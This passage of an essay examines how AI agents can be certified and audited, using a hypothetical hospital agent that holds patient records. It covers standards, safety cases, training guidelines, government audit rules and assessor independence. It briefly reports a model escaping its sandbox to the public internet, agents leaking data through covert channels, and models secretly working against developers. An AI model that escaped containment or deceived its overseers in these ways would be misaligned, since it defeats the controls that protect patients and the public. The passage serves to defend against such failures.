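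For the hospital, AIUC-1 has the advantage of examining the whole agent, including its tools. Adversarial scenarios could well reveal that the agent repeats a patient's record to a stranger. Such scenarios are poorly suited to showing how much fifty correct statistics together reveal about Maria, because no single answer looks like a leak.

AIUC-1 also draws on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. A vendor can earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate by assigning responsibilities and reviewing risks properly, even if one of its agents has an open internet connection.

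| Approach | What it examines | Who decides | Main gap for the hospital agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | A product's stated security functions, in one configuration | A national body, using a laboratory's report | Harmful use of permitted access |
| NIST SP 800-226 | A differential privacy claim | Whoever applies the checklist | No certificate, and little on what an agent does |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | A certification company | Whether a particular agent's limits work |
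| AIUC-1 | An agent's behaviour in tests, and its vendor's controls | AIUC, using an audit firm's report | Attacks that nobody tried, and slow leaks through statistics |

Official standards for developers are at an earlier stage. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, offers in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) to help companies work out good practice that could later inform formal standards. It says it does not seek to impose requirements.

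### Safety cases

When no standard fits a system, its developer can instead write a safety case for it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In industries such as nuclear power, the operator writes the case and a regulator decides whether to accept it.

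Suppose the hospital claims that no message from a stranger can make its agent mail out Maria's record. Its safety case would split this into smaller claims:

1. The agent can reach the outside world only through the mail service. The evidence is the proxy's rules and the tests of the sandbox.
2. The mail service accepts only requests that carry the hospital's own key. The evidence is a test with a stranger's key.
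3. The label checker blocks mail to anyone who may not read the record. The evidence is a proof or a review of its code.
4. Every record carries the right label. The evidence is a check of how the hospital assigns labels, which is probably the weakest part.

An assessor can challenge each of the four claims separately, then ask whether together they are enough to support the conclusion. Here they are not quite enough, because an agent might still signal a few facts through its choice of appointment times. The hospital would have to add a claim about covert channels or narrow its conclusion.

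*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to encourage companies to write and share safety cases, to support outside reviewers, and to consider using the cases to judge compliance with future laws. On 28 September 2026, eight days after one of its models reached the public internet, OpenAI adopted part of this idea for its own training and published guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It now believes that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.

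OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". Aircraft engineers can rely on decades of data about how metal fails, but each new model may find ways out of a sandbox that no earlier model found. Evidence about one model therefore applies less to the next.

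*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the requirements in OpenAI's AI training safety guidelines. The safety argument must cover the model's training, the sandbox and the infrastructure beneath it, and live monitoring. If staff don't acknowledge an important alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new flaw might undermine the argument, the company must be ready to pause every run that depends on it.

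A hospital could easily copy the dissenting report and the automatic pause. The guidelines are less useful as a model of independence, because OpenAI's own executives hold the veto. The guidelines also apply to models in training, so a hospital can't treat them as evidence about an agent it has bought.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Reviewers would have to rely on loose judgement while under great pressure to let development continue, and companies might carry on as before with the reviewers' approval. Two companies with similar models might also get different verdicts, because nobody can write a precise standard for safety cases.

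Something similar happened in aviation. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had been largely a paperwork exercise, and that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

Westover's objection applies most strongly to claims about what a model will choose to do, and much less to fixed limits, such as a calendar tool that can't cancel appointments. It still matters for the claim that the agent can't escape its microVM, because a more capable model might be able to.

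### Rules that require auditors

AI companies will soon need many more outside assessors. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the US administration's name for AI). Under the accord, companies should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

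The deadlines followed on 3 December. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

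The accord covers sandboxing indirectly, through company controls meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The other risks Mascellino lists are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Personal data is not on the list, so an auditor could complete the audit without looking at differential privacy.

Illinois has gone further with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The law resembles those of California and New York, which focus on developers' published safety frameworks and their reports of serious incidents. An Illinois auditor would therefore probably examine sandboxing where a developer's framework relies on it, but would have little reason to examine how a hospital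 protects patients' privacy in the statistics it publishes.

Neither set of rules applies to a hospital that uses an agent. They may help the hospital indirectly by increasing the supply of trained assessors and by giving it a better idea of whether the model's developer can control its own systems.

### When the model changes every week

A Common Criteria evaluation usually takes months, while a vendor may update an agent every week. If the agent were tested quarterly, about 13 weekly versions would reach patients between tests. Strict certificates can also make a system less safe, because a vendor has a reason to leave a flaw in place if installing the fix voids the certificate. Some sandbox vendors are already slow to pass on security fixes.

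The hospital can avoid much of this problem by certifying the limits outside the model. The noise program gives the same guarantee whichever model sends the queries, so its proof still holds after every model update. Updates don't affect the proxy's list of addresses either. Only evidence that depends on the model's abilities needs renewing, mainly the results of the attacks on the sandbox. The assessor can automate these attacks and run them before each new model goes into use.

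To allow for security fixes, the certificate can require a fast, safe update process instead of a fixed version. The draft voids the certificate if the hospital fails to install a fix, which gives the hospital a reason to update promptly. The vendor would sign each new version, rerun the proofs and tests, and send the assessor the results. This relies on the vendor's honesty between the assessor's visits, so the assessor should also test some versions without warning.

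A hospital might also avoid looking for problems that could make it lose the certificate. Westover similarly worries that AI companies might stop giving models tasks that could provoke bad behaviour. The standard can prevent this by specifying the required tests and letting the assessor run them. It should also treat a fault that the hospital finds, reports and fixes more leniently than one it hides.

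### Access and independence

Assessors can judge only what the vendor lets them see. In November, OpenAI invited four outside organisations to study its training from within, including Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that six Apollo staff were to spend four months inside the company. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, then complained that OpenAI had limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. Whoever is right, the two sides would have had less to dispute if they had signed and published a written scope at the start.

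Access also depends on staff who are willing to talk to outsiders. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, warn in the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that fear and unclear rules inside the company weaken outside accountability. Their warning deserves some weight because Korbak was the contact for METR's investigation of the July break-in and Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, but the letter gives only their side of a disputed dismissal. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, treats the case as evidence against leaving companies to regulate themselves.

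Even an assessor with full access may examine the wrong system. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Tang (2026) points out that when a developer publishes an outside assessment, nobody else can confirm that the assessors tested the system in use or that their transcripts are complete. Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, contrasts this with operating systems, whose developers increasingly use reproducible builds that let outsiders compile the same source code and compare the hashes. The hospital can partly make up for this by comparing the hashes in its certificate with an attestation report from the running server.

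Financial incentives also threaten a certifier's independence. Under the Common Criteria, the vendor usually pays the laboratory, but a national body checks the laboratory's work. AIUC writes its standard, runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, so the only outside check is an audit firm that also sells the service. AIUC's insurance business gives it a reason to test carefully, because an insurer loses money when a certified agent causes a loss it has covered, but it also gains customers by certifying more agents. A hospital could ask for the full test report, or have a public body choose the assessor and bill the vendor.

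In a March 2025 article for *MIT Technology Review*, Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argued for open agent software, which any independent group can inspect to see whether people have appropriate control. They contrasted it with proprietary systems whose workings are hidden from outsiders. Hugging Face hosts open models and publishes its own open agent software, so it benefits from this view, but there are also good technical reasons for it. Differential privacy doesn't rely on a secret method, so the hospital can publish its noise program and its value of ε as long as it hides the records and the noise it drew. Outsiders can also find flaws that one assessor misses, as Mironov did when he examined systems that other researchers had designed with care.

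The objection that openness also helps attackers is fair when applied to publishing the hospital's passwords, patient data or unfixed flaws. It is weaker when applied to publishing a sandbox's design, because a guarantee that depends on keeping the design secret is a weak one. The hospital could offer outsiders a copy of the whole system filled with invented patient records and pay them for the flaws they find.

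Testers of the hospital's constraints need the code for those constraints and a way to run the agent. They can have both without a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Tang found that publishing the weights of one recommendation system could have helped fraudsters and still wouldn't have shown which system was running.

### Reading too much into a certificate

*What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* considers an agent that handles a charity's confidential donor records and never leaks one in an assessor's 10,000 tests. The paper separates four claims: nobody saw a leak in those tests, the agent passed the test suite, it won't leak in use, and it can't leak. People often infer the third claim, or even the fourth, from the first two.

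An agent that leaked in 3 of every 10,000 requests would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, so an assessor who wants 95% confidence can't rule out a rate that high. At 500 requests a day, that rate would mean about one leak a week. The calculation also assumes that real requests resemble the tests, but an attacker will look for requests that don't.

Readers can also miss the assumptions behind a certificate. Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned a Common Criteria certificate at level 4 in 2002, but the requirements it met assumed well-managed, non-hostile users and covered only careless or casual attempts to break in. A buyer who saw only "level 4" could easily have trusted it against determined attackers. Long notes that safety engineers, too, usually consider a system's intended use and leave out deliberate attacks. An assessor with that background might pass an agent because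 it books appointments reliably, without checking what a malicious message could make it do.

Mitchell and her colleagues introduced a partial remedy for this problem, model cards, which are short documents that describe how well a model works, what it is for and which uses are out of scope. She told the Institute for Security and Technology that companies used to release models with no information, so people assumed that the models worked for everything. Model cards became common partly because a team can finish and launch a document. A one-page card for the hospital agent could state that outsiders can learn little about any patient from the published statistics, and also that nobody has certified that the agent will book the right clinic.
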